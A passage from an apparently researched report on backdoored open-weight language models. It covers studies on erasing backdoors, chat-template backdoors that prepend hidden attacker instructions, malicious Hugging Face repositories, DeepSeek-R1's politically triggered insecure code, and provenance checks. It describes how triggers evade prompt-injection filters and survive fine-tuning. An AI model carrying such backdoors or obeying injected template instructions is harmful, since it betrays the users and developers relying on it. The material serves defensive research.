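| Erased | ASR and FTR below 5%, trigger usually not recognised | 56 |
| Rerouted | ASR at most 5%, trigger recognised at least half the time | 19 |
| Weakened | Results between the other categories | 10 |
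| Unchanged | ASR at least 50% | 15 |

The reported erasure rate of about 56% thus refers to these 100 experiments, and the other three outcomes make up the remaining 44%.

The categories are rough. Some of the most persistent backdoors dropped from an ASR of 100% to between 54% and 77% but still counted as unchanged. For most triggers, the researchers tested each agent on only 16 to 40 triggered tasks. An agent that never carried out the attacker's action in 16 tests could still have a true ASR of about 17%.

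"Rerouted" also covers two different results. A's trigger caused B's action at least half the time in only 8 of the 19 cases. In several others, the agent recognised the trigger but carried out neither action. Some of the 56 backdoors counted as "erased" had in fact been rerouted. The agent carried out B's action but did not write the phrase that would have shown it had recognised A's trigger.

#### What affected the outcome

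A was never classified as unchanged when both triggers were the same type, such as two languages. Huang and colleagues suggest that the two triggers share a link between recognition and action, and that B's training overwrites it. Their experiment may have created this shared link, because agents announced every trigger of one type with the same phrase. A real attacker has no reason to make the model announce its trigger.

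How well a backdoor persisted also depended on the attacker's training data. Huang and colleagues rebuilt five of the most persistent backdoors using example sessions generated by a different language model. The new versions initially worked as well as the originals, but installing B erased four of the five.

Some erasures may have had little to do with B. Half of the examples used to install B were ordinary sessions, and ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor by itself. Huang and colleagues did not compare their results with those from the same amount of training on ordinary sessions alone.

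#### Removing the known backdoor

In the second step, Huang and colleagues trained the agent on tasks that contained B's trigger. In one version, the agent learned to ignore the trigger and do the user's task. In the other, it learned to announce the trigger, decline the harmful action and then do the task.

Huang and colleagues report that this step erased almost all the original backdoors that had survived the first. In 40 runs they report in detail, B's ASR never exceeded 2% afterwards. A's ASR was below 5% in 21 of 22 runs with the first version and in 14 of 18 with the second. Many of the original backdoors in these runs had already stopped working, so the figures do not measure the effect of the second step alone. With the first version, the agents' success on ordinary tasks fell by about 4 percentage points.

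In all three models checked, agents trained with the second version still recognised B's trigger on every triggered input, even though they no longer carried out the action. Training a model to refuse when it sees a trigger can therefore preserve its ability to recognise the trigger. Huang and colleagues cite a similar finding from *Sleeper Agents*, in which adversarial training may have taught models to recognise triggers better instead of removing the behaviour.

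Traces of A can remain even when the agent behaves normally. Huang and colleagues used a method called the Jacobian lens to estimate which words each layer's activations make more likely. In one agent that had gone through both steps, A's trigger no longer caused a money transfer, but activations in some intermediate layers still made words related to the trigger more likely.

#### Several backdoors in one model

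An attacker can plant more than one backdoor. When Huang and colleagues installed two to four together, adding a known backdoor afterwards erased only 28 of 78 (about 36%). Most of the additional survivors were rerouted or weakened, and few were unchanged.

Training away one backdoor also weakened many of the others. In one test, the defender knew one of the original triggers and trained the agent to ignore it. This lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of 52 of the 60 other backdoors below 5%. Removing the internet-address trigger was least effective against the others, and in one case a French-language trigger that caused a money transfer kept an ASR of 100%. In a more realistic test, the defender knew none of the original triggers, and instead planted a new backdoor and then removed it. This also removed 19 of 21 original backdoors.

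All these results come from one model and one set of simulated tasks. The original backdoors were also ordinary. Backdoors designed to survive later training, such as those from PersistBD and P-Trojan, would probably be harder to erase.

### When the two backdoors have different aims

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) used the same approach against backdoors that made chatbots comply with harmful requests. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for three triggers in Llama 3.1 8B.

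| Defence | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% |
| Known backdoor, planted and removed | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% |

Results for Qwen and Mistral models of similar size were about as good. To explain the results, Iwahana and colleagues measured the average change each trigger made to the model's activations. In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same kind changed the activations in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For some triggers of different kinds, the similarity was 0.6 to 0.8. Training that cancels one change should therefore partly cancel the other.

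The method barely worked when the planted backdoor had a different aim from the attacker's. For example, removing a backdoor that made the model insult the user hardly affected one that made it comply with harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues therefore assume that the defender knows the attacker's aim, but not necessarily the trigger.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) found that removing one backdoor sometimes suppresses others that have different effects. The study covered eight backdoors in six language models and removed one at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Removing those that changed the text to capital or lower-case letters did the same. Two backdoors that wrote a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds. The same amount of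 training on clean text left the backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B intact, so ordinary forgetting cannot explain these results. However, all eight triggers consisted of three rare words, so the model may partly have learned to ignore odd groups of words.

### When the trigger stays unknown

The researchers in these studies knew every trigger, so they could test whether a backdoor had survived. A developer who does not know the attacker's trigger can test only the known backdoor, and removing that one is weak evidence that the attacker's is gone too. In all 40 of Huang and colleagues' detailed runs, the known backdoor's ASR fell to 2% or less, but in five of them the ASR of the attacker's original backdoor stayed at 5% or higher.

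Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor also suppressed another when it changed the model's activations in much the same way as removing the second backdoor directly. Calculating this similarity requires inputs with the second backdoor's trigger, so the method cannot be used when that trigger is unknown.

A developer could instead test the method on a copy of the model by planting several backdoors with different triggers and aims, then removing only one. If some of the others survive, the method is unreliable for that model. Even if there are 20 others and all of them disappear, up to about 14% of backdoors of those kinds could still survive the method. The attacker's backdoor may also differ from the planted ones or be designed to resist the defence. Iwahana and colleagues did not test attackers who knew how their method worked.

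Training meant to remove a backdoor is itself a form of fine-tuning, so it could activate a dormant backdoor. A developer should therefore scan the model again afterwards.

Further training can still reduce the risk. If 1% of downloaded models had a backdoor and the training removed it from 90% of those, the share with a backdoor would fall to 0.1%. The developer could not tell which models still had one, and the training would achieve the 90% rate only if the attackers' backdoors were as easy to remove as the ones used to test the method.

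## From one poisoned model to many compromised systems

Pillar Security (2025), a company that studies attacks on AI systems, warned that developers could build a single poisoned model into thousands of applications. Such warnings rest on four premises: developers adopt the poisoned model, the backdoor survives their training, the attacker can get the trigger into the finished systems, and nobody notices in time.

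All four premises must be true of the same system. A popular chatbot may contain the backdoor but never receive the trigger, and an agent may read the trigger every day after its developer's training has removed the backdoor. One premise can also make another less likely to be true. A company that trains a product extensively may make it a more valuable target, but extensive training is also more likely to weaken the backdoor.

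### Why the ASR is not the share of compromised systems

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack succeeds, so the 20% ASR that Zhan and colleagues report for one coding agent does not mean that a fifth of all models built from the same base would be compromised. The backdoor might fire on one triggered input in five in every descendant, or it might fire every time in a fifth of them and never in the rest.

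The experiments described so far tested tasks and training methods that the researchers chose themselves. To estimate what share of the models derived from a backdoored base are compromised, researchers would have to sample models that many developers had made from the same base for their own purposes.

Suppose, for example, that 1,000 systems descend from one base model, the backdoor survives in 400 of them with an ASR of 20%, and the attacker can get the trigger into 50 of those 400. One attempt on each of the 50 would compromise about 10 systems. Ten independent attempts on each would compromise about 45, because the chance of at least one success per system is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If the ASR were 100%, one attempt on each would compromise all 50.

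For an attacker who can keep trying, the number of systems within reach therefore matters much more than the attack success rate. But attempts on similar inputs tend to succeed or fail together, so ten attempts would probably achieve less than calculated.

### How many models descend from one base

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family relations of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One family begins with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 146 derivatives over five generations. IBM's model had 18 direct descendants, 13 of them quantised copies and five fine-tuned models. Only two of the fine-tuned models had descendants, so the other 128 derivatives all come from those two. An attacker could have reached many of them by poisoning one of these two models, without access to IBM.

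The makers of the quantised copies do not train them further, so a backdoor that was active at release would probably work almost as well in those copies, even if fine-tuning removes it completely from other models.

Family trees like this one rely on uploaders to name the parent model. They also leave out products that companies never upload, such as Composer 2, so the real number of descendants is higher. Laufer and colleagues found that related models resemble one another, but they compared the models' descriptions, including details such as licences and languages, so the resemblance is not evidence that hidden behaviour passes from parent to child.

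Downloads on Hugging Face are highly concentrated. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads from the site up to August 2025. The 2,875 models that ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week made up about 0.3% of the models but 49.6% of the downloads.

The concentration of downloads had fallen for several years but began to rise again in 2025. Among models less than a year old, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team together accounted for 14% of downloads in the year to August 2025. Three groups that mainly repackage other people's models, for example by quantising them, accounted for over 22%. The largest, lmstudio-community, alone had 16.4%.

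This concentration helps attackers only if they control one of the popular models. The best-known base models come from large companies, so an outsider would have to break into the company, recruit an employee or persuade developers to download an altered copy from elsewhere. A popular repackager would be a tempting target, but its files mostly serve people who want to run a model, since developers who want to train one usually start from the original weights.

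Download counts also exaggerate use. Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day, because automated programs download some models repeatedly without doing anything useful with them. One widely used program downloads a small, outdated Meta model every time its developers run their tests.

### Impersonated models

Attackers have already tricked people into downloading fake models. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). The following month, an account called Open-OSS published an imitation with an almost identical description. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that the imitation became the top trending repository on Hugging Face, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours.

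HiddenLayer, a security company, says these numbers are almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two patterns typical of automatically created accounts. The instructions told users to start a script, which on Windows downloaded software that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The number of people who ran the script is unknown. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

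A campaign that began in September 2026 published repositories imitating small test versions of Qwen2. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*, reports that the company Pluto Security found 31 of these repositories, with more than 32,000 downloads. The repositories used a setting called trust_remote_code, which lets a model's files run code when a user loads them. This code mined cryptocurrency, and in some cases it gave the attacker remote control of the server. After Hugging Face removed the first accounts, 19 more repositories appeared within days.

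These cases show that a familiar name and a high download count can attract users, but to spread a backdoor through weights, an attacker must also supply a model that works well enough for developers to keep it after testing. The most popular fake Qwen2 repository had 28,412 downloads but contained no model, so anyone trying to fine-tune it would have discovered the fraud immediately. Developers would probably also have rejected Zhan and colleagues' backdoored 30-billion-parameter model after testing it.

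### The cost of planting a backdoor

Planting unwanted behaviour in an existing model takes little time or money. In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer who also works for the security company Semgrep, reported that ten poisoned training examples were enough to make an open-weight model reliably write insecure code, with a flaw that would let an attacker run commands on the machine that used it. According to Digital Trends, the process took about an hour and cost less than 100 dollars.

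Paxton-Fear had first fine-tuned a model to make a harmless change, writing names in JavaScript code in a different style. The model did so even when she told it to use the usual style, as *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* recounts. She also found larger models easier to poison than smaller ones.

Anthropic found no such advantage when it poisoned models during pretraining. The same number of poisoned documents worked about equally well in models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Both results suggest that model size offers little protection, though they concern different stages of training and different target behaviours.

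The 100 dollars paid only for planting the flaw. An attacker who wants to compromise downstream models must also get developers to adopt the poisoned model, then hope that the developers' own training does not remove the flaw. According to Digital Trends, the model in the test reliably wrote insecure code, but that behavior may not have depended on a trigger. If it didn't, a developer who checked code the model wrote for security flaws would have a good chance of finding the problem.

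A backdoor's survival is much less certain than its planting. After the developer's training, attack success rates for Zhan and colleagues' coding agents ranged from 7% to 76%. Methods such as PersistBD and T-MTB make survival more likely, but they require more skill and a better guess about the developer's plans than Paxton-Fear's ten examples did.

### Getting the trigger into the system

A chatbot that only answers its user is a poor target, because an attacker who types in the trigger is the one who receives the answer. The attacker may get hidden instructions or help that the chatbot would normally refuse, but this does not directly harm other users. To affect them, the attacker needs a trigger that those users will write on their own, such as a mention of a common topic. The attacker then cannot control when the trigger appears, and the developer's clean data are more likely to contain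 it and weaken the backdoor.

An agent that reads outside files is easier to attack because the attacker can put the trigger in a public code repository, a web page or an email that the agent may read while working for its owner. The owner never sees the trigger arrive, and the agent has the owner's permissions.

An attacker does not have to deliver a trigger that users will supply in their ordinary work. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes five open-weight models, each backdoored with a single LoRA adapter. The trigger was a request to change a file belonging to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. The models behaved normally on every other task tested but put malicious code into all their changes to the kernel. An attacker would only have to wait for a kernel developer to use the model, although the malicious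 code would still have to get past reviewers.

Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* suggests another such trigger, a session that looks like an administrator's. The backdoor would then fire when the agent was likely to have the broadest permissions.

#### Comparison with prompt injection

An attacker who can get an agent to read their text might not need a backdoor. They can write instructions into a file and hope the agent follows them, which is called indirect prompt injection. This attack works against agents built on any model, whereas a backdoor works only if the agent's model descends from the poisoned one.

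Unlike an injected prompt, a backdoor's trigger need not look like an instruction. If the trigger is an ordinary-looking comment, a filter that searches files for suspicious commands would probably leave it in place, and training the model to ignore commands in files might not change how it responds to the comment. Backdoors are therefore most useful against agents that already resist prompt injection, and attackers will have more reason to try poisoned models as that resistance improves.

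The trigger can also fail to reach the model. The agent may read only part of a file, or the program that runs it may shorten a long session and cut out the trigger. In Sumit and colleagues' Gemma students, the trigger mostly failed unless it came at the end of the instruction, and an attacker who writes into a file may not control that position. Even if the backdoor fires, an agent without internet access cannot upload credentials, and one that asks for approval before running a command gives its owner a chance to refuse.

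### Backdoors in the chat template

An attacker can avoid the uncertainty about training by leaving the weights alone. Most language models come with a chat template, a short program that turns the conversation into the exact text the model reads. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, showed how to put a backdoor there. Let T be the original template, m the conversation, τ a trigger phrase and π the attacker's instructions. The altered template produces

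T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains τ

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

The attacker's instructions come before the developer's system prompt, and the user never sees them. The model follows them as it would any other instructions from its operator. The attacker doesn't need to train the model, and adds fewer than ten lines to a template that may have hundreds.

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families. When the trigger was present, the models' accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% on average. Other templates made them include the attacker's web addresses in their answers more than 80% of the time. Without the trigger, performance did not measurably change. The attack also took control of agents in two collections of simulated tasks and got past all the prompt-injection defences they offered. Defences that check incoming text miss the instructions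 because the template adds them afterwards.

Fine-tuning cannot weaken this backdoor, because it is not in the weights, but the backdoor disappears if the developer writes a new template or restores the original maker's. In this design, the trigger must be in the user's latest message, so a phrase hidden in a file would activate the backdoor only if the agent's software passed the file's contents to the model as a user message.

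An altered template is much easier to find than an altered weight, because it is readable text. Many people use models in GGUF, a format that packs the weights and template into one file. In April 2026, Hugging Face had over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories, but Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates among them, so most repositories must share a template with others. Comparing a template with the original maker's version would reveal a change.

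Hugging Face's automatic scans nevertheless missed the poisoned templates that Fogel and colleagues uploaded. Pillar Security, where Fogel works, had reported the problem in June 2025 to Hugging Face and to the makers of LM Studio, a program for running models. Their replies indicated that they did not consider it a flaw in their platforms and that users were responsible for vetting models. According to Pillar Security, an attacker could also make Hugging Face's website display a clean template while the downloaded file contained a malicious one.

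### What a scan of Hugging Face found

In November 2026, attackers were using altered templates against real users. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the security project Malspark published a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by 27 November. Downloads reached 2,807 before Hugging Face removed the models two days later, according to *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃, 2026).

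The account Mir2k had uploaded two models with a Windows program hidden at the end of each file, after the weights, in a part that software for running models never reads. The program could steal passwords and give the attacker control of the computer. On 26 November, the attacker changed the templates so that the models began every answer with a command that would extract and start the program.

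The three models from the other account, timdedid, were aimed at coding agents. When the user's message contained a trigger phrase, the template added a false system instruction to download and run a script. These models come closest to the backdoors in the research literature because they behaved normally until the trigger appeared. However, their target behaviour came from the template, and the attack required no change to the weights.

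The word "victims" in the title overstates what the scan measured. Düzgün notes that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Chatting with a Mir2k model did not by itself infect anyone, because the user still had to run the command (*Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян*, 2026). The timdedid models required an agent with permission to run commands, and what their script did is unknown.

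#### What the scan could not see

Düzgün released a tool with the report, gguf-radar, which checks templates and looks for hidden data without running the model, so it can't detect a backdoor trained into the weights. The tool can also rebuild a clean copy of a malicious file, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so a backdoor in them would remain. The scan found five malicious models in 3.27 million, or about 1.5 per million, but this figure covers only the kinds of attack that the scan could recognise.

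The other known incidents were conventional malware too. The fake Privacy Filter and Qwen2 repositories ran malicious scripts. An earlier case, nullifAI, described in heise online's *Hugging Face*, used a file format that can run code when somebody loads the model.

As of late November 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a backdoor in a base model's weights passing to another developer's model outside an experiment. Such cases may be rare or nonexistent because criminals have simpler ways to make money. Pluto Security estimates that the operator of the fake Qwen2 models earned about $5,000 without doing any work on a model. A backdoor in the weights might take months to reach a useful target, so it would suit espionage better than theft.

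The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none exist. To confirm one, an investigator would need to find the trigger, show that the base model reacted to it before the developer trained it further, and rule out an accidental weakness. Few attacked organisations could do this, and some might keep the result secret.

### Whether anyone would notice

Automatic checks have missed attacks much simpler than a backdoor in the weights. Hugging Face uses scanners from Protect AI and JFrog, but according to Antipov, they did not flag the most popular fake Qwen2 repository. The scanners looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, but the attacker had written a new script in ordinary Python.

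Developers also know less than they used to about how their base models were made. Longpre and colleagues found that models with publicly available training data accounted for 79% of downloads in 2022 but only about 40% in 2025. When the data isn't public, nobody outside the company that trained the model can search it for poisoned examples.

Isaac Evans and Cris Thomas, Paxton-Fear's colleagues at Semgrep, argue that even with public weights, people can hardly predict how a model will behave. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* objects that this confuses two problems. People reverse engineer something to learn how it works when its source is secret, but a developer worried about poisoning needs to know whether someone has tampered with the model. On this view, signatures and reliable records of a model's origin would help more than understanding the weights better.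 Neither would help if the model's original maker had planted the backdoor.

An attacker who uses a backdoor widely also takes a greater risk of discovery. Suppose each attack has a 5% chance of leading someone to the base model. If the attacker targets the 45 systems in the earlier example, the chance that at least one attack does so is 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or about 90%. With only five targets, it is about 23%. A careful attacker might therefore use the backdoor against only a few valuable targets.

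Finding a backdoor in one descendant could protect all the others, but only if their developers know which base model they used and hear about the problem. Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, so customers who learned of a flaw in Kimi would not have known that it might affect them. Developers would also need to replace the base model and repeat their own training, so many systems could remain vulnerable for months after the discovery.

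### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive topics

A model can react to particular words even if nobody planned it. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, wrote less secure code when its system prompt mentioned certain topics. When the prompt mentioned none of these topics, 19% of the model's code had vulnerabilities, compared with 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code less secure.

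The topics had nothing to do with the programming tasks. CrowdStrike used 50 tasks and 121 variations of the system prompt, and ran each combination five times. It used another language model to judge the security of the code, and compared that model's judgements with a human analyst's on 85 answers. The model identified vulnerable code correctly 91% of the time.

The change is 8.2 percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes as an increase of almost 50%. Each variation produced 250 answers. If the 19% also comes from 250 answers, a difference this large would arise by chance roughly 3% of the time, so a few of the 121 variations could show one by luck. The result is more convincing because several related topics had the same effect, and CrowdStrike reports that some of these effects were statistically significant.

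DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, the model wrote a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning and then refused. CrowdStrike ran the weights directly, without any filters DeepSeek might use in its own app, so the refusals must come from the model itself.

#### Intent

The insecure code partly fits the definition of a backdoor, because a harmful behaviour becomes more common when the input contains particular words. The definition also requires an attacker who chose the trigger and the behaviour, and CrowdStrike found no evidence of one. The company thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code.

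CrowdStrike suggests that DeepSeek may have trained the model to follow Chinese rules on political content, and that the model came to associate the banned subjects with bad behaviour in general. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment. The refusals are easier to explain as a direct result of such training, because Chinese law requires AI services to avoid content that the government considers subversive.

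The insecure code is equally dangerous to a company in Tibet whether or not anyone intended it. But intent affects what a developer should expect from further training, because an attacker may have designed the backdoor to survive fine-tuning. An accidental association might also survive, since a developer's clean examples would seldom mention Tibet or Falun Gong.

#### A possible case of inheritance

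CrowdStrike also tested a smaller version of R1, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on R1's written answers. The results were largely the same, though the smaller model's biases were often more extreme. Since the two models started from different weights but reacted to the same topics, the results suggest that the behaviour passed from R1 to the smaller model through text.

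The bias CrowdStrike reports in a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek may be the closest thing to an inherited backdoor in a widely used model, but the evidence is incomplete. CrowdStrike does not report results for the same Llama model trained on answers from a teacher without the bias. Mansurov and colleagues found that a student learned almost none of its teacher's backdoor from the teacher's text when the prompts did not contain the trigger. If DeepSeek's distillation data included answers about Tibet or Falun Gong, the student could have learned the bias directly from those answers.

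CrowdStrike advises companies to test coding models in the environment where they will use them, because general benchmarks are not enough. A company in Tibet that followed this advice would include its location in the test prompts and could compare the results with those for another location.

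## What provenance checks on model hubs can establish

A developer can test a model in its intended setting, as CrowdStrike advises, and can also check its provenance, which is the record of who made it, from what, and by which steps. Checking provenance involves four questions. Is this the file that the publisher released? Who is the publisher? Which models did the publisher make it from? Does it behave as claimed?

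Suppose a company called Alder uploads a base model with a hidden backdoor. Birch fine-tunes it into a coding model, and Cedar fine-tunes Birch's model for one programming language. A developer then downloads Cedar's model, a second-generation derivative of Alder's.

| Check on Cedar's model | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file matches a published hash | Who published the hash |
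| Signature | Cedar's key signed these files, and nobody has changed them since | Whether Cedar, Birch and Alder are trustworthy |
| Malware scan | The file contains no malicious code that the scanner recognises | What the weights do |
| Model card or bill of materials | What Cedar states about the model's origin | Whether the statement is true and complete |
| Test of descent | The model probably descends from Birch's | Whether the backdoor survived |
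| Behavioural test | How the model responds to the tested inputs | How it responds to an untested trigger |

### Hashes and signatures

SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single weight gives a different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same number. Matching hashes therefore show that two files are identical. But an attacker who can replace a model on a web page can often replace the hash next to it too.

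A digital signature connects the hash to a publisher, who signs with a private key. Anyone can check the result with the matching public key:

σ = Sign( private key, m )

Verify( public key, m, σ ) = valid or invalid

OpenSSF Model Signing, a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, uses one signature to cover a list of the model's files and their hashes. The list can include the weights, configuration files and tokenizer (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). To verify a model, the developer recalculates the hashes and then checks the signature. If somebody has altered a listed file that contains the chat template, the check fails. A copy repackaged in another format, such as GGUF, consists of new files, so the original signature doesn't cover it.

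A signature can confirm who published a model only if the developer knows which key or identity to expect. A publisher can sign with a company certificate, their own key, or Sigstore, a service that links signatures to online identities. Sigstore records each signature in a public log from which entries cannot be removed, according to PyPI's *Model Signing*. The account that published the fake Privacy Filter could have signed it with its own key, and the signature would have been valid.

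Hugging Face also lets users sign their commits (recorded changes to a repository) and marks those with a valid signature as "Verified" (*2024 Security Feature Highlights*). Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that a signed commit guarantees a file's origin but not its safety.

#### A valid signature on a backdoored model

If Alder signs its backdoored model, every check of the signature succeeds, because the signature proves only that Alder released the model. The checks would also succeed if an attacker had planted the backdoor without Alder's knowledge before Alder signed the files.

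A record of how the model was made helps less than it does for ordinary software. Standards such as SLSA and in-toto let a publisher sign statements about each step of a build. For ordinary software, a sceptic can often check the record by repeating the build and comparing hashes. Training can't be checked this way, Cesarano and Monperrus explain, because small variations in the order of calculations and in rounding accumulate over millions of steps. Two untampered runs of the same procedure give different weights, so a mismatch is not evidence of tampering. An attacker who controls the training cluster can also produce a poisoned model with a valid record.

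Some steps, however, can be repeated exactly. If Cedar had only quantised Birch's model, the developer could run the same quantisation program on Birch's weights and compare the hash of the result with the hash of Cedar's model. Cesarano and Monperrus recommend checking such steps this way, so that only the training would have to be taken on trust. They also suggest running training on hardware that can certify what it executed, but nobody yet does this at the scale of the largest models.

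Signatures are still useful against outsiders because they reveal altered copies and make it harder to impersonate a well-known publisher. Google (2023) gives the example of PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which researchers uploaded a tampered language model under a name resembling the original developer's. With signing, such a model would either fail verification or be traceable to its signer. Signatures also help after someone discovers a backdoor, because they identify exactly which files are affected. Developers can then look for models made from those files, if there are reliable records of descent.

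### File formats and malware scans

Many model files use pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Some of these instructions can import and run other code, so just loading a malicious pickle file can compromise a computer. The safetensors format avoids this danger by storing the weights as plain data. Converting Alder's model from pickle to safetensors would remove any malicious instructions, but it would copy the weights exactly, including the backdoor.

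Hugging Face scans every file whenever somebody changes a repository, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. The antivirus program ClamAV looks for known malware, and a separate scan lists the code that each pickle file would import, without running it. Hugging Face warns that the pickle scan is not foolproof and that users are responsible for deciding whether a file is safe.

Outside companies also scan files on Hugging Face. JFrog examines the code inside model files and tries to reduce false alarms, because such code is often harmless (Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*). *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* (Carreira and Quintero, October 2025) announced that VirusTotal would check files from more than 2.2 million public repositories against its malware database.

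All these scans check for malicious software. A "safe" result for Cedar's model means that they found none, and is not evidence of how the model will respond to Alder's trigger.

### Declared lineage and bills of materials

On Hugging Face, uploaders can name the model they started from in a field called base_model. The site uses this field to display the base model and lets users search for models derived from that base. It also infers whether the new model is a fine-tuned version, an adapter, a quantised copy or a merge of several models. In May 2026 it added a filter that hides all derived models, alongside one that lists only a chosen type of derivative (Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026)).

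These records depend on what uploaders declare. If Cedar names Birch's model and Birch names Alder's, anyone can follow the chain in either direction. If Birch leaves the field blank, the records no longer link Cedar's model to Alder's, even though Cedar named Birch's. The field also names a repository, which may hold several versions over time, so it may not show which version Birch used.

*Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) used 2,055 pairs of base models and models derived from them, mostly by fine-tuning. The dataset had removed the structured section of each model card, which can contain the base_model field. A simple program that extracted model names from the remaining text found the correct base model in 54.3% of cases. The base model was almost always the first one named, so a program can often recover a missing declaration. The 54.3% figure does not measure how many uploaders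 leave the field blank, because the benchmark only contains models with a known base.

*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) tries to fill in missing metadata and reconstruct the relations between models. It excludes very recent uploads because their metadata are often incomplete or still changing. A new model may therefore be hardest to trace when many people first download it.

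A bill of materials is a more systematic record. For ordinary software, it lists components and versions in machine-readable form. An AI bill of materials can add base models, datasets and training details. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats, can record which model came from which, but they do not verify this cryptographically, as Sharif points out in a proposal for a new internet standard. Cedar could sign its bill of materials, but the signature would prove only that Cedar made the statement.

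Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a merged model can have several parents, and that a distilled model comes from a teacher, a set of prompts and often a separate base model. Existing standards such as SLSA and in-toto, however, assume repeatable steps with a single parent. Bills of materials and model cards describe individual models, but nothing reliably connects these descriptions across organisations.

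One way to connect them would be for each developer to sign a short record that contains the hashes of both models:

record = Sign( Birch's private key, hash of Birch's model, hash of Alder's model, "fine-tuned" )

Cedar's record would in turn contain the hash of Birch's model. A search for Alder's hash would then lead to Birch and from there to Cedar, even if both had renamed their models. Birch could still lie or publish no record. Companies may have commercial reasons to hide which model they started from, as Cursor's silence about Kimi K2.5 at the launch of Composer 2 suggests.

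### Testing descent from the weights

When the records are missing or false, an investigator can compare the models themselves. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for whether a suspected child model was fine-tuned from a particular parent. The test is intended mainly for ownership disputes, in which the parent's owner provides evidence to a trusted examiner.

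The test assumes that fine-tuning preserves some of the parent's knowledge and changes the rest. The examiner first constructs a third model, called the evolution model, to represent what changed:

θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C

Here θ_P and θ_C are the weights of the parent and child, and θ₀ is the weights from which the parent's training started. If one weight was 1.0 at the start, 1.5 in the parent and 1.7 in the child, fine-tuning changed it by 0.2. Its value in the evolution model is the starting value minus that change, or 0.8.

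The examiner then gives all three models the same test inputs. For an image classifier, these are typical images of each class and images near the boundary between two classes. For a language model, they are 300 prompts on subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, each answered five times. A small neural network converts each model's responses into a vector, which gives h_P, h_C and h_Δ. Another network, Φ, combines the vectors of the child and the evolution model. The final score is

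S = sim( h_P, Φ(h_C, h_Δ) )

where sim is the cosine similarity. If C really came from P, what the child kept and what it changed should together resemble the parent's knowledge, so the score should be high. Shang and colleagues trained both networks on pairs of models whose relationship they knew.

In families of small image classifiers, parents and children scored about 0.83 to 0.88, grandparents and grandchildren about 0.54 to 0.57, and great-grandparents and great-grandchildren about 0.39 to 0.45. Unrelated models mostly scored below 0.2. A threshold of 0.3 therefore separated related models from unrelated ones, and a threshold of 0.7 identified direct parents. In the example, Cedar's model should score about 0.85 against Birch's and about 0.55 against Alder's.

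The table gives the error rates for finding descendants, alongside those of Neural Phylogeny, an earlier method that Shang and colleagues ran on the same models.

| Models | True descendants detected | Unrelated models wrongly flagged | Neural Phylogeny, detected / wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 image classifiers | 99–100% | 0–2% | 42–60% / 7–21% |
| MobileNet-V2 image classifiers | 99–100% | 0–1% | 63–73% / 11–17% |
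| Stable Diffusion 2 image generators | 100% | 2% | 91–94% / 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B family | 97% | 2% | 80% / 33% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B family | 99% | 1% | 79% / 21% |

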